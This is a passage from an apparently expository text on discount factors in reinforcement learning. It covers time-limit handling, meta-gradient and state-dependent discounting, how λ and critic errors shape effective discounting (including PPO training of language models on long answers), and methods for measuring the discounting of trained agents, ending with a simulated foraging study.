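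Monte Carlo estimation keeps value from spreading to cells that are out of reach, but the agent still doesn't know what time step it is. In another of Pardo and colleagues' tasks, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last step. If the episode has more than one step, an agent that can't observe the time does best by never jumping.

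They also used a standard actor-critic algorithm to compare agents with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. The time input improved performance and made it more stable, most clearly at γ = 1, where agents without it often failed drastically. This agrees with the Atari results of Moghimi and colleagues, where a time input also seemed to help.

Whether the agent should receive the time as an input depends on the task. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, an agent that receives the time leaps just before the limit to gain distance, and would fall if the simulation continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

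The same confusion could affect a world model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives γ × (1 − done) as the usual discount for imagined training, where done is 1 when an episode ends. If the recordings also set done to 1 at a time limit, the model learns to treat interruptions as a risk of the episode ending. With γ = 0.997 and interruptions every 1,000 steps, a model without access to the elapsed time would shorten the agent's horizon from 333 steps to about 250, or to about 44 if interruptions came every 50 steps.

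### Adjusting γ during training

The best γ for training depends on the environment. When Samiei and colleagues spread out the 40 rewards in their collecting task, the best horizon rose from 16 to 32 steps. The best γ was also higher when there were fewer rewards.

However, raising γ can change the agent's preference more than once. In another example from Samiei and colleagues, one path gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second path is worth 50γ − 50γ², so the agent prefers it only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Agents with very short or very long horizons choose the first path.

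Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust γ as it learns:

1. The agent updates its network on one sample of experience, using the current γ.
2. It calculates how a slightly different γ would have changed that update.
3. It evaluates the updated network on the next sample, using a fixed reference discount γ′.
4. It moves γ in the direction that would have improved this evaluation.

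Suppose the agent is learning to predict undiscounted rewards, so the reference discount γ′ is 1. It values the current state at 4 and the next at 5, there is no immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. The update target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.05. If the next sampled return from that state is 8, the estimate was too low, so the agent raises γ. If the initial values were instead 10 and 12, the estimate would rise to 10.08. The same return of 8 would mean the estimate was too high, so the agent would lower γ. Since γ′ is 1 in both cases, the changes in γ correct errors in the estimates and do not reflect a preference about when rewards arrive.

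Xu and colleagues demonstrate this on a ten-step chain where γ can differ by state. Half the steps give a reward of 0.1, and the others give a random reward that averages zero but varies much more. With γ′ = 1, meaning the objective doesn't discount, the algorithm learned a high γ for the steady steps and a low γ for the noisy ones. Risk doesn't vary between the states, so the low values only keep noise out of the training targets.

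In the Atari experiments, Xu and colleagues used one γ for all states because a state-dependent γ had shown no significant benefit in preliminary tests. The agent's training discount is therefore exponential at any moment, although its rate changes over training. Changing γ can make the existing value estimates out of date, so the network also receives γ as an input and can learn values for a range of discount factors.

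A designer must still choose γ′, which Xu and colleagues say should ideally be a good proxy for the true objective. In its simplest form, the method also accounts only for the immediate effect of γ on the next update, so it could miss a γ that slows learning now but leads to a better policy later.

Xu and colleagues reported the best results at the time on 57 Atari games. Samiei and colleagues object that methods of this kind still depend on a single exponential horizon. They left comparing their agent with other adaptive methods to future work, so their results neither confirm nor refute the benefit.

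An agent can also choose from a fixed list of discount factors. Agent57, an Atari agent from DeepMind, trains a family of policies with different discount factors and exploration bonuses, and a bandit algorithm learns which policy to use from the scores of recent episodes. The agent's effective discount can therefore change between episodes, but within an episode it follows a policy trained with one γ. Because the policies also differ in their exploration bonuses, a higher score doesn't show that the choice of γ was responsible.

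### Discount factors that depend on the state or transition

A discount factor can also be part of the task. According to Pardo and colleagues, Martha White proposed in 2017 treating a series of episodes as one continuing task with a variable discount factor. In the corridor, stepping out of room 4 would give the reward of 10 and lead straight to room 0 of the next episode. If the discount factor is 0 on that transition and 0.9 on all others, the agent ignores the next episode and values every room as before.

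Silviu Pitis gave a more general argument in 2019, which Fedus and colleagues summarise as a characterisation of rational sequential choice that allows the discount rate to depend on the state and the action. Such an argument has two core requirements. The first is that the agent's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. The agent must rank all gambles consistently, keep its preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third one, and treat no outcome as so good or bad that its probability stops mattering. An agent that obeys these axioms ranks gambles by their average utility.

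The second requirement is time consistency in ranking the plans that the agent could follow after an action. The agent then has two utility functions for those plans, one from before the action and one from after, and both rank every gamble over the plans identically. Two such functions can differ only in their zero point and their scale, so

U(s, a, plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, plan)],

where Γ(s, a) is positive. R acts as the reward and Γ as the discount factor. Nothing in the two requirements makes Γ the same for every state and action, so a single constant γ is an additional assumption. Γ can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the product of the factors shrinks fast enough in the long run to keep the values finite.

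Discounting of this kind doesn't cause preference reversals, because each factor depends on the transition, not on its delay from the present. Suppose Γ is 0.7 for waiting in one room and 0.99 for waiting in another, and the agent can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait a step for 1.3. It takes the 1 in the first room, where waiting is worth 0.91, and waits in the second, where waiting is worth 1.29. If it had planned these choices in advance, it would have chosen the same way.

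An experimenter who tested the agent early in the first room and late in the second might still conclude that it had become more patient over time. Testing it at both times in the same room would show that the room caused the difference.

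## Errors in learned values and the training algorithm's own discounting

An agent with a fixed γ can still discount at a different rate because learning is imperfect. Value estimates often shrink with distance from a reward, and some training algorithms weaken the signal from distant rewards. Designers may not intend either effect. In language-model training, where γ is usually 1, such effects have made training runs fail. Designers also choose a low γ deliberately, because it can produce a policy that scores better on an undiscounted objective.

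### Shrinkage in bootstrapping

Suppose that each bootstrapped update, or backup, keeps only a share ρ of the next value, perhaps because the training penalises large outputs. The learned values then satisfy

V(s) = r + γρV(s′),

which is the Bellman equation for an agent with discount factor γρ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.98, the effective factor is 0.970, and the rule-of-thumb horizon falls from 100 steps to 34. A 2 per cent loss is hard to notice at any one state, but it lowers the weight on a reward 100 steps away from 0.366 to 0.049.

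If the share varies with distance, the weight on a reward t steps away is γᵗ × ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ, where ρⱼ is the share that survives the jth backup from the reward. This is exponential only if all the shares are equal.

*Human irrationality* (2021), which models biased human planners, includes a rule from Alexander and Brown that has no γ and divides each backup by 1 + kV(s′). In a corridor with a single reward R at the end, the values going backwards are R, R/(1 + kR), R/(1 + 2kR) and so on. This is a hyperbola with steepness kR, so the rule discounts large rewards more steeply than small ones. With k = 0.05, the weight at ten steps is 0.667 for a reward of 1 and 0.167 for a reward of 10.

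Although the curve is hyperbolic, the agent's preference between two such rewards never reverses. The value V of a reward R at distance t satisfies 1/V = 1/R + kt. When two rewards both come one step closer, 1/V falls by k for each, so their order stays the same. The order is also preserved whenever every backup applies the same increasing function to the next value.

The rule also makes the measured discount depend on the procedure. If an experimenter offers a reward of 1 in ten steps and varies the immediate reward, the agent is indifferent at 0.667, which is the measured weight. The weight falls to 0.5 if the experimenter instead offers 1 immediately and varies the reward in ten steps, because the agent is then indifferent at 2. With a delay of more than 20 steps, no delayed reward is large enough to match an immediate reward of 1.

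Incomplete training can have a similar effect. *Human irrationality* also models a short-sighted planner as one that performs only h rounds of Bellman updates. If all estimates start at zero, each round carries reward information back one step. With γ = 1, the planner therefore gives full weight to the next h rewards and none to later ones. An agent whose training stopped too early could look impatient for this reason, and more training would make it look more patient.

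### Forecasts that get noisier with distance

Shrinking a distant value can also be the right response to poor information. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show that an agent that cares equally about all rewards can act as if it discounted hyperbolically when it forecasts distant rewards less accurately.

Suppose that the true value u of a reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σᵤ². The agent's forecast s equals u plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance σ²t, where t is the delay. If the agent estimates u as ws, its expected squared error is

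(1 − w)²σᵤ² + w²σ²t.

The first term is the cost of shrinking a correct signal, and the second is the cost of trusting a noisy one. The sum is smallest at

w = σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σ²t) = 1/(1 + αt), with α = σ²/σᵤ².

Bayes' rule also gives the forecast a weight of 1/(1 + αt). Since the errors average to zero, the average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1 + αt). The steepness α is the ratio of noise to real variation, so the agent looks more impatient when its forecasts are worse or when rewards of this kind vary less.

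Whether discounting looks hyperbolic depends on how the variance of the error, v(t), grows with delay. The apparent discount rate is v′(t)/(σᵤ² + v(t)), which falls with delay whenever v grows linearly or more slowly. Exponential discounting requires the variance to grow exponentially. Gabaix and Laibson consider that assumption heroic for people, but it might hold for an agent that plans with a learned model whose errors multiply at every simulated step.

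The estimates shrink towards the average reward that the agent expects, which need not be zero. If that average is 1 and α = 0.1, the agent estimates a reward of 3 ten steps away as 2 on average, and a reward of 0.5 at the same delay as 0.75. It therefore seems to discount the first reward and to value the second more because it is delayed.

The same argument applies to a critic trained to minimise squared error. Its best prediction is the average return over all the situations its inputs can't distinguish. If the inputs carry little information about distant rewards, its predictions move towards the average return in the training data.

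### Reversals caused by better information

Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 can choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 13 five steps later. When the first reward is 20 steps away, the average estimates are 3.33 and 3.71, which favours waiting. When the first reward is available immediately, they are 10 and 8.67, which favours taking it.

The agent can't predict this shift, as an observer who knows the true values could, because it considers each estimate as likely to rise as to fall. Its change of choice is compatible with time consistency because it results from learning more. The agent has learned the value of the nearer reward precisely, while the value of the later one is still uncertain.

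Gabaix and Laibson point out that such an agent would not give up anything to commit itself in advance. Like the blackbird choosing between two bushes, it does better by waiting to decide until it knows more.

They write that all agents would take the early reward once it is immediate, but their formula for choice probabilities implies that only a majority would, because the signal about the later reward is still noisy. If σᵤ is 10 in the example, about 52 per cent of agents prefer to wait when the early reward is 20 steps away, and about 61 per cent take it when it is immediate. An experimenter would need many trials to detect this reversal.

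Choices alone may not reveal the cause. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fits a standard model of noisy choice to this agent's decisions will recover 1/(1 + αt) as its discount function, even though the agent has no time preference. To find the cause, the researcher would have to change the agent's information. A fixed time preference would not explain why monkeys in one study they cite acted as if they discounted by 10 per cent per second in an abstract choice on a screen, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing.

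### What λ does to distant rewards

Generalised advantage estimation has a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, which sets how fast the weights on longer estimates shrink. Let δₜ be the difference between what the critic predicted at step t and what it predicts one step later, counting the reward in between:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

The estimated advantage of the action at step t is then

δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + ….

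The factor γλ applies to the critic's errors, not to the rewards, although it resembles a steeper discount. If the critic is exact, its later errors average to zero because its predictions already account for what the policy will do. The expected estimate is then the average of δₜ, which equals the action's true advantage for any value of λ.

Now suppose that the critic predicts only the next n rewards correctly and ignores all later ones. An action leads to a reward of 1 at distance D, further away than n, and the alternative leads to nothing. The critic doesn't register the reward until D − n steps after the action, when its prediction jumps by γⁿ. The formula multiplies this jump by (γλ)^(D−n), so the reward adds

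γᴰλ^(D−n)

to the estimated advantage. If D is n or less, the critic registers the reward immediately and the weight is γᴰ.

With γ = 1, λ = 0.95, n = 50 and D = 100, the weight is 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.077. The table compares this curve with a hyperbola that has the same weight at 100 steps.

| Distance of the reward | Weight with λ = 0.95 and n = 50 | Hyperbola with k = 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.455 |
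| 50 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 60 | 0.599 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.040 |

The hyperbola's discount rate falls with distance, whereas the training signal's rate is zero up to 50 steps and 5 per cent per step after that. A reward of 1 that is 100 steps away therefore produces a weaker signal than a reward of 0.1 that is 10 steps away. This is an estimation error, and it disappears if the critic learns to predict further ahead.

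*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* draws the same distinction between the two parameters. If the objective is undiscounted, a γ below 1 biases the update even when the critic is accurate, while a λ below 1 biases it only when the critic is inaccurate. Designers accept this bias because a lower λ reduces noise. In the paper's experiments on a simulated two-legged robot, the best results came from γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

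### Long answers from language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The model gets a reward only at the end, when a program checks its answer. With γ = 1, as is common in this field, a correct answer earns the same return whatever its length.

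Yuan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. With the usual λ = 0.95, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The program that checked the answers was unlikely to favour any particular length, so they looked for the cause in the training algorithm and found two problems with the critic.

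The first problem was the critic's starting point. Designers often initialize the critic as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's prediction therefore rises as the answer gets longer, so each token seems to improve the outcome. These false gains add up over the tokens still to come, giving early tokens larger advantages than late ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushed the model towards shorter answers, which an observer could mistake for impatience.

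The second problem was the decay from λ. If the critic's predictions carry no information, a token that comes T − t tokens before the end receives the final reward with weight λ^(T−t). At 200 tokens before the end, this weight is less than 0.004 per cent. The critic's training targets used the same λ, so the critic also received almost no signal about early tokens.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a fixed model, with λ = 1, until its predictions settled. During the main training, they kept λ = 1 for the critic and used 0.95 for the policy. The score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and they report that both changes were essential. In the formula above, the changes increased n, the distance over which the critic predicts well, without changing the policy's λ.

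They also argue that training the critic with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy's update. This is true of the prediction that the algorithm subtracts as a baseline. But when the policy's λ is below 1, the critic's predictions also stand in for later rewards, and errors in those predictions bias the update.

*VAPO* (2025) keeps both changes and adapts the policy's λ to the length of each answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of this research, gives the rule as λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the answer's length and α is a setting the designer chooses. With α = 0.1, for example, λ is 0.99 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for one of 10,000. The weights on the critic's errors then sum to about αl, so the signal's reach grows in proportion to the answer's length. If the critic contributes nothing, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight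 of about e^(−1/α), whatever the length.

*VAPO* scored 60, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for the best earlier method without a critic. The method also uses several other techniques, so this gain doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive λ. Methods without a critic can avoid the decay entirely. Group relative policy optimisation, for instance, compares answers to the same question and gives feedback on each answer as a whole.

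A designer who wants short answers can set γ below 1, which changes the objective itself. A correct answer of T tokens is then worth γᵀ. Suppose a model can write 1,000 tokens and be right 60 per cent of the time, or write 5,000 and be right 90 per cent. With γ = 0.9999, the two options have almost the same expected value, 0.543 and 0.546. With γ = 0.9998, the short answer has an expected value of 0.491 and the long one 0.331.

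The effect of discounting on answer length depends on how the designer scores mistakes. If a wrong answer earns 0, its discounted value is 0 at any length, so discounting doesn't favor shorter wrong answers. If a wrong answer earns −1, its discounted value is −γᵀ, where T is the answer's length. This value is closer to zero for longer answers, so a model that is likely to fail gets a higher expected return by writing more.

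### The missing factor γᵗ

Many algorithms that train a policy directly follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. For a discounted return, it is the average of

Σ γᵗ Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Q_γ is the action's discounted value and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Tang and colleagues report that practical implementations usually leave out γᵗ but keep the discount inside Q_γ. With the factor in place and γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would have only 0.7 per cent of the influence of a decision at the start.

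If the policy has separate parameters for every state, the omission mainly affects the speed of learning, because each state's update still favours the action with the highest discounted value from that state. If states share parameters, as in a neural network, the omission can also change which policy the agent learns.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses left or right in one room at the start and in another at step 100. The rooms look identical to it, so it must make the same choice in both. In the first room, left gives a reward of 1 immediately and right gives nothing. In the second, right gives a reward of 2 immediately and left gives the same reward 100 steps later.

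| | Always left | Always right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undiscounted total | 3 | 2 |
| Discounted total from the start | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Sum of the two local discounted payoffs | 1.73 | 2 |

Left is better with or without discounting. But the shortened update compares the sums in the last row, where each room's payoff starts with full weight, so it moves the policy towards right.

In general, the shortened update is not the gradient of any objective, a result that Tang and colleagues credit to Nota and Thomas. Thomas had already analysed the use of γ as a way to reduce noise in an undiscounted problem in 2014. Tang and colleagues show that the update is nevertheless part of the gradient of the undiscounted return. Their starting point is an identity that builds the value at a higher discount factor γ′ from values at a lower one:

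V_γ′(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + (γ′ − γ) E[V_γ(s₁) + γ′V_γ(s₂) + γ′²V_γ(s₃) + …].

In the five-room corridor with γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 1, room 0 has a value of 6.56, and the later rooms have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Adding a tenth of the later rooms' sum to 6.56 gives 10, the undiscounted value of room 0.

The policy affects the right-hand side in two ways, through the discounted value of each state and how often the agent visits it. The shortened update includes only the first effect. In the example with two rooms, it leaves out that choosing left leads to states whose value rises as the delayed reward gets closer. The result holds exactly only if the end of the episode depends on the state, so a task with a time limit must include the elapsed time in its state.

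### Moving between two discount factors

Applying the identity repeatedly gives a series that starts with V_γ and approaches V_γ′. Tang and colleagues call it a Taylor expansion, and a designer can stop after any number of terms. Each choice implies its own effective discount function. With one correction term, it is

d(t) = γᵗ + t(γ′ − γ)γᵗ⁻¹.

For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999, the weight is 0.999 at one step, 0.699 at 100 steps and 0.0004 at 1,000 steps. The curve is close to that of the higher discount factor, γ′, at short delays and falls far below it at long delays. Its discount rate rises with delay, as in the example with λ, even though each of the two original discount factors gives a constant rate.

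More terms reduce the systematic error but can add noise. When Tang and colleagues tested this on a random task with ten states, the error of estimates from sampled data fell at first and then rose slightly as they added terms. Fewer terms worked best when the original value estimates were noisier.

On simulated robots, PPO with one correction term generally did better than ordinary PPO with γ = 0.99 or 0.999. However, the best setting mixed 1 per cent of the expansion with 99 per cent of the ordinary estimate. If the two estimates were scaled as the formulas imply, this would raise the discount weight at 100 steps only from 0.366 to 0.369. A longer horizon may therefore not be the main reason for the improvement.

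### Why a lower γ can improve the policy

Suppose the objective is undiscounted and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. One action leads to a reward of 1 ten steps later, and the other doesn't. Every step also adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the action. The agent tries each action in 100 episodes and picks the one with the higher average discounted return.

| γ | Weight on the useful reward | Standard deviation of one return | Chance of choosing correctly |
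| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 2.3 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 3.2 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 7.1 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 31.6 | 59% |

The agent that trains on the true objective does little better than chance, because random rewards over a thousand steps make the useful one hard to detect. Discounting removes most of this noise, but a very low γ also removes the useful reward.

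The best γ depends on the amount of data. Suppose the second action instead pays 0.7 immediately. With unlimited data, an agent with γ = 1 always chooses correctly, but an agent with γ = 0.95 values the delayed reward at 0.599 and always takes the immediate 0.7. Jiang and co-authors described a trade-off of this kind in 2015, between the error from planning over too short a horizon and the error from limited data.

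A high γ also reduces the gap between the values of good and bad actions. In room 0 of the corridor, stepping forward is worth 6.56 and staying is worth 5.90 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 9.61 and 9.51, so a much smaller error in the estimates can make the agent choose to stay.

In machine learning, regularisation means restricting a model so that it doesn't fit the noise in its data. Tang and colleagues cite Amit and co-authors (2020) as evidence that a low γ has this effect when data are scarce. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the effect as occurring in methods that bootstrap. Training with γ when the objective has γ′ is a form of shrinkage, because it is the same as using γ′ and keeping a share ρ = γ/γ′ of each next value. Training with 0.95 for an objective with 0.99 keeps about 96 per cent.

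This kind of regularisation is crude because a single γ shrinks the value of a state the agent has visited ten thousand times by the same share as that of a state it has visited ten times. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the right amount of shrinkage depends on how noisy each estimate is. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also mention a theoretical objection by Naik and co-authors, that discounting may favour policies that are worse when rewards are not discounted.

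Moghimi and colleagues warn that the variance of bootstrapped updates grows sharply as γ approaches 1, which makes training unstable and slow. Tang and colleagues' poor results with γ = 0.999 fit this warning, but their simulated robots earn rewards throughout the episode, and the noise from these rewards accumulates. If a language model instead gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of its undiscounted return is at most 0.25, however long the answer. Yuan and colleagues likewise argue that reducing noise matters less for a critic when the reward comes only at the end.

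The training algorithm matters too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), Nguyen, Le and colleagues trained agents to adjust the population size of a genetic algorithm, which searches by mutating and combining candidate solutions. A conventional γ consistently reduced performance when episode lengths varied greatly. Setting γ to 1 solved this problem for a form of deep Q-learning, but PPO had trouble with high variance, and extensive hyperparameter tuning did not produce an effective policy.

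## Measuring discounting in trained reinforcement learning agents

An experimenter can measure an agent's effective discount function by offering it choices, reading its value estimates, or inferring the discount weights from its ordinary behaviour. Researchers have published few such measurements on trained agents other than language models. The clearest comes from a study of simulated foraging, in which the agents stayed too long in a depleting food patch, on average by about as much as their training discount predicts.

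### Offering choices

The most direct procedure is to find the agent's indifference points. For each of several delays t, the experimenter varies a delayed reward R until the agent chooses it as often as an immediate reward of 1. The experimenter then fits γᵗ and 1/(1 + kt) to the resulting weights, 1/R, and compares the errors.

The readings in this table are invented to show how the comparison works. They don't come from a real agent.

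| Delay in steps | Later reward that matches 1 now (invented) | Weight | Exponential fit, γ = 0.974 | Hyperbolic fit, k = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.952 | 0.949 | 0.943 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.870 | 0.877 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.769 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| 50 | 2.60 | 0.385 | 0.268 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 3.90 | 0.256 | 0.072 | 0.250 |

Both curves fit every reading up to ten steps to within 0.01. A reward delayed by 100 steps would have to be 13.9 to match an immediate reward of 1 under the exponential curve, but only 4 under the hyperbola.

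The weights are wrong if the agent doesn't value rewards in proportion to their size. For example, an agent trained with all rewards clipped at 1 would value the larger reward at only 1, so no offer would make it indifferent and it would look infinitely impatient.

The psychologist James Mazur's 1987 adjusting-delay procedure avoids this problem by keeping both rewards fixed and varying the delay of the larger one. Suppose the larger reward is twice the smaller, and the smaller arrives after t steps. A hyperbolic agent is indifferent when the larger arrives after 2t + 1/k steps, and an exponential agent when it arrives after t + ln 2/(−ln γ) steps. Plotting the larger reward's delay against the smaller's therefore gives a line with a slope of 2 for the hyperbolic agent and 1 for the exponential agent. With k = 0.05, for example, the hyperbolic agent's matching delays for t = 0, 10 and 20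 are 20, 40 and 60 steps. For an exponential agent with the same delay at t = 0, they are 20, 30 and 40 steps.

Choices are noisy when an agent values the two options almost equally, so fitting a discount function requires a model of the noise. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, includes a version of Mazur's hyperbolic model for people who choose between money today and 100 after some number of days. It estimates the steepness k and the scale of the choice noise separately. If a trained agent explores by choosing between the two options at random on 20 per cent of trials, it will take the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however bad that option is. This doesn't move the point where it chooses each option equally often. Random moves on the way to the later reward distort the measurement more, because they delay or prevent the reward, so the experimenter should switch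 exploration off during the test.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends forced choices between two options because they separate preference from effort and planning. This works for a system that only has to name an option, but a robot or game agent usually has to walk to the later reward and may avoid it because it walks badly.

Such an agent may also never have faced a choice like the one in the test. If it trained in a corridor without a side door, its reaction to one in the test depends on how its network generalises, which may have little to do with delay. The experimenter can reduce this problem by including many different offers in training and keeping the test offers within the same range.

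An agent's beliefs about the reward can also look like discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, show that the decision to wait depends only on the difference between the reward's growth rate and the discount rate. An agent that has learned to expect rewards to shrink by 2 per cent per step will therefore choose as if its discount rate were 2 percentage points higher. A termination risk from training has the same effect if the agent still expects it during the test.

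### Reading the value estimates

If the agent has a value function, the experimenter can place it at known distances from a single reward R and record its estimates. With exponential discounting, the value n steps away is Rγⁿ, so

ln V(n) = ln R + n ln γ.

Under exponential discounting, the logarithm of the value falls in a straight line with slope ln γ as distance from the reward increases. Under hyperbolic discounting, it follows a curve that is steep near the reward and flattens further away. In the invented example, the logarithm of the weight is −0.26 at ten steps and −1.4 at 100 steps, whereas a straight line would reach −2.6 at 100 steps.

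This method doesn't require the agent to make choices, and an unknown reward scale changes only the height of the line. But a constant error in the estimates can make an exponential curve look hyperbolic. If γ is 0.95 and the network adds 0.05 to every estimate for a reward of 1, the apparent discount rate is 4.8 per cent per step over the first ten steps but only 1.6 per cent between steps 50 and 100. The experimenter can correct for this by recording estimates in the same places without the reward and subtracting them from the original estimates.

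Exploration during training can affect the slope. If an exploring agent sometimes ends the episode by leaving through an unrewarded door, a critic that estimates the value of this behaviour should learn an effective discount factor below γ, as it would with any other risk of termination. Q-learning leaves out this risk because its targets use the value of the best next action, even when the agent explores instead.

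Distance must also be measured as the number of steps the agent actually takes. If the agent makes longer detours when it starts further away, plotting against the shortest distance will overstate the discounting.

In actor-critic methods, the policy is separate from the critic, so the agent's choices may not reflect exponential discounting even if the critic's value estimates decline exponentially with delay. Fedus and colleagues compared learned values with true ones at known distances in Pathworld, but they did this to measure errors in the learned values, not to recover an unknown discount function.

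### Inferring discounting from ordinary behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics, dynamic discrete choice modelling, estimate an agent's discount factor from its behaviour, without a special test. The researcher records what the agent does in each state, assumes that it maximises discounted reward with some random noise, and looks for the rewards and discount factor that best explain its actions. If the rewards are known, this can work well, as it did in the simulations of Schultheis and colleagues.

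If the rewards are unknown, the data generally can't determine the discount factor γ. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of rewards reproduces the observed choices exactly, so more data of the same kind don't help. Abbring and Daljord (2018) set out this result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

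In the five-room corridor, for example, suppose the smallest immediate reward for which an agent would give up the walk is 5 in room 0, 6.17 in room 2 and 7.62 in room 4. These figures fit an agent with γ = 0.9 and a final reward of 7.62. They also fit an agent with γ = 0.99 and the same final reward if it receives a penalty of 0.53 for each step from rooms 0 and 1 and 0.65 for each step from rooms 2 and 3, so an observer who can't see the penalties can't tell the two agents apart.

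But if the observer knows that every step costs the same, only γ = 0.9 fits. A constant cost cancels when the observer subtracts one payment from the next, which leaves

γ² = (6.17 − 5)/(7.62 − 6.17) = 0.81.

Economists call such an assumption an *exclusion restriction*, meaning that the immediate reward is the same in two situations that lead to different futures. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance, where patients paid 25 per cent of further costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost. Patients who care only about the present will not cut back until they reach the threshold, while patients who look ahead will start earlier, although the current price is the same for both.

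An exclusion restriction may still leave several possible discount factors. In an example with three states and two actions, Abbring and Daljord find that 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same data. An agent may respond weakly to a change in its future because it discounts a large difference heavily, or because the difference is small even with little discounting. They prove that this ambiguity disappears in optimal stopping problems, where one action ends the process. A door that ends the episode therefore works well in an experiment. For agents that give all future rewards an extra discount on top of the exponential one, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two restrictions.

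These results also assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the noise in the agent's choices. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that if the noise could have almost any distribution, every discount factor is possible again.

Observing several agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that behaviour under two known discount factors can reveal the reward up to a constant, if the agents' objective includes a bonus for randomness. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the harder case where the discount factors are unknown. In a small test problem with two agents, every pair of discount factors they tried was compatible with some reward function. With three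 agents, only the true set was compatible with one, in this problem and in two others.

That test used the agents' exact policies, which an observer would normally have to estimate. One of Yao and colleagues' two algorithms estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 for the three agents in the small problem. These estimates ranked the agents correctly, but the values were wrong. Estimates of this kind can show which agent is more patient, but not how much more patient it is.

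### Agents that forage

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simulated flat world with two food patches. A fresh patch gave a reward of 1/30 per step, which fell by about 1 per cent with every step the agent spent inside. Entering one patch restored the other. The agent earned nothing while travelling between them, so it had to decide when to leave.

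Ecologists compare animals' behaviour in such tasks with the predictions of the marginal value theorem. A forager that maximises its average reward should leave when the patch's reward rate falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel. An agent that discounts should stay longer, because leaving gives up immediate reward for reward that comes only after the journey to a fresh patch. With the study's average travel time of 58 steps, the best time to leave is about 91 steps without discounting, 93 with γ = 0.999 and 118 with γ = 0.99.

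Wispinski and colleagues trained 12 agents with an actor-critic algorithm, three at each of four discount factors. The distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 metres in training, and they tested each agent for 50 episodes at 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres. The agents left a patch after 122 steps on average, and stayed 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches.

On average, the agents left 15.8 steps later than the optimal time given by the marginal value theorem (standard error 2.7). The researchers then simulated the best leaving time for each agent's discount factor. The agents left only 0.9 steps later than these simulated times (standard error 2.8).

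Agents with a higher γ also overstayed less, by about 2.8 steps for each 0.001 added to γ, with a standard error of 1.0. The slope between the calculated leaving times for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 is almost the same. This is good evidence that the training discount changed behaviour in the expected direction by roughly the expected amount.

The average makes the agreement look closer than it is. With 12 agents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 steps early to 7 steps late. The agents also left too late at 6 and 8 metres and too early at 12, and these errors partly cancel in the average. A different γ would move the predicted leaving time in the same direction at every distance, so it couldn't remove both errors. The agents may have adjusted too little to the distance, which would be a failure of learning rather than an effect of discounting.

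The figure of 15.8 steps probably understates how far the agents were from the best undiscounted behaviour, because Wispinski and colleagues calculated that benchmark from each agent's own average reward. An agent that overstays earns less on average, which makes a later departure look correct.

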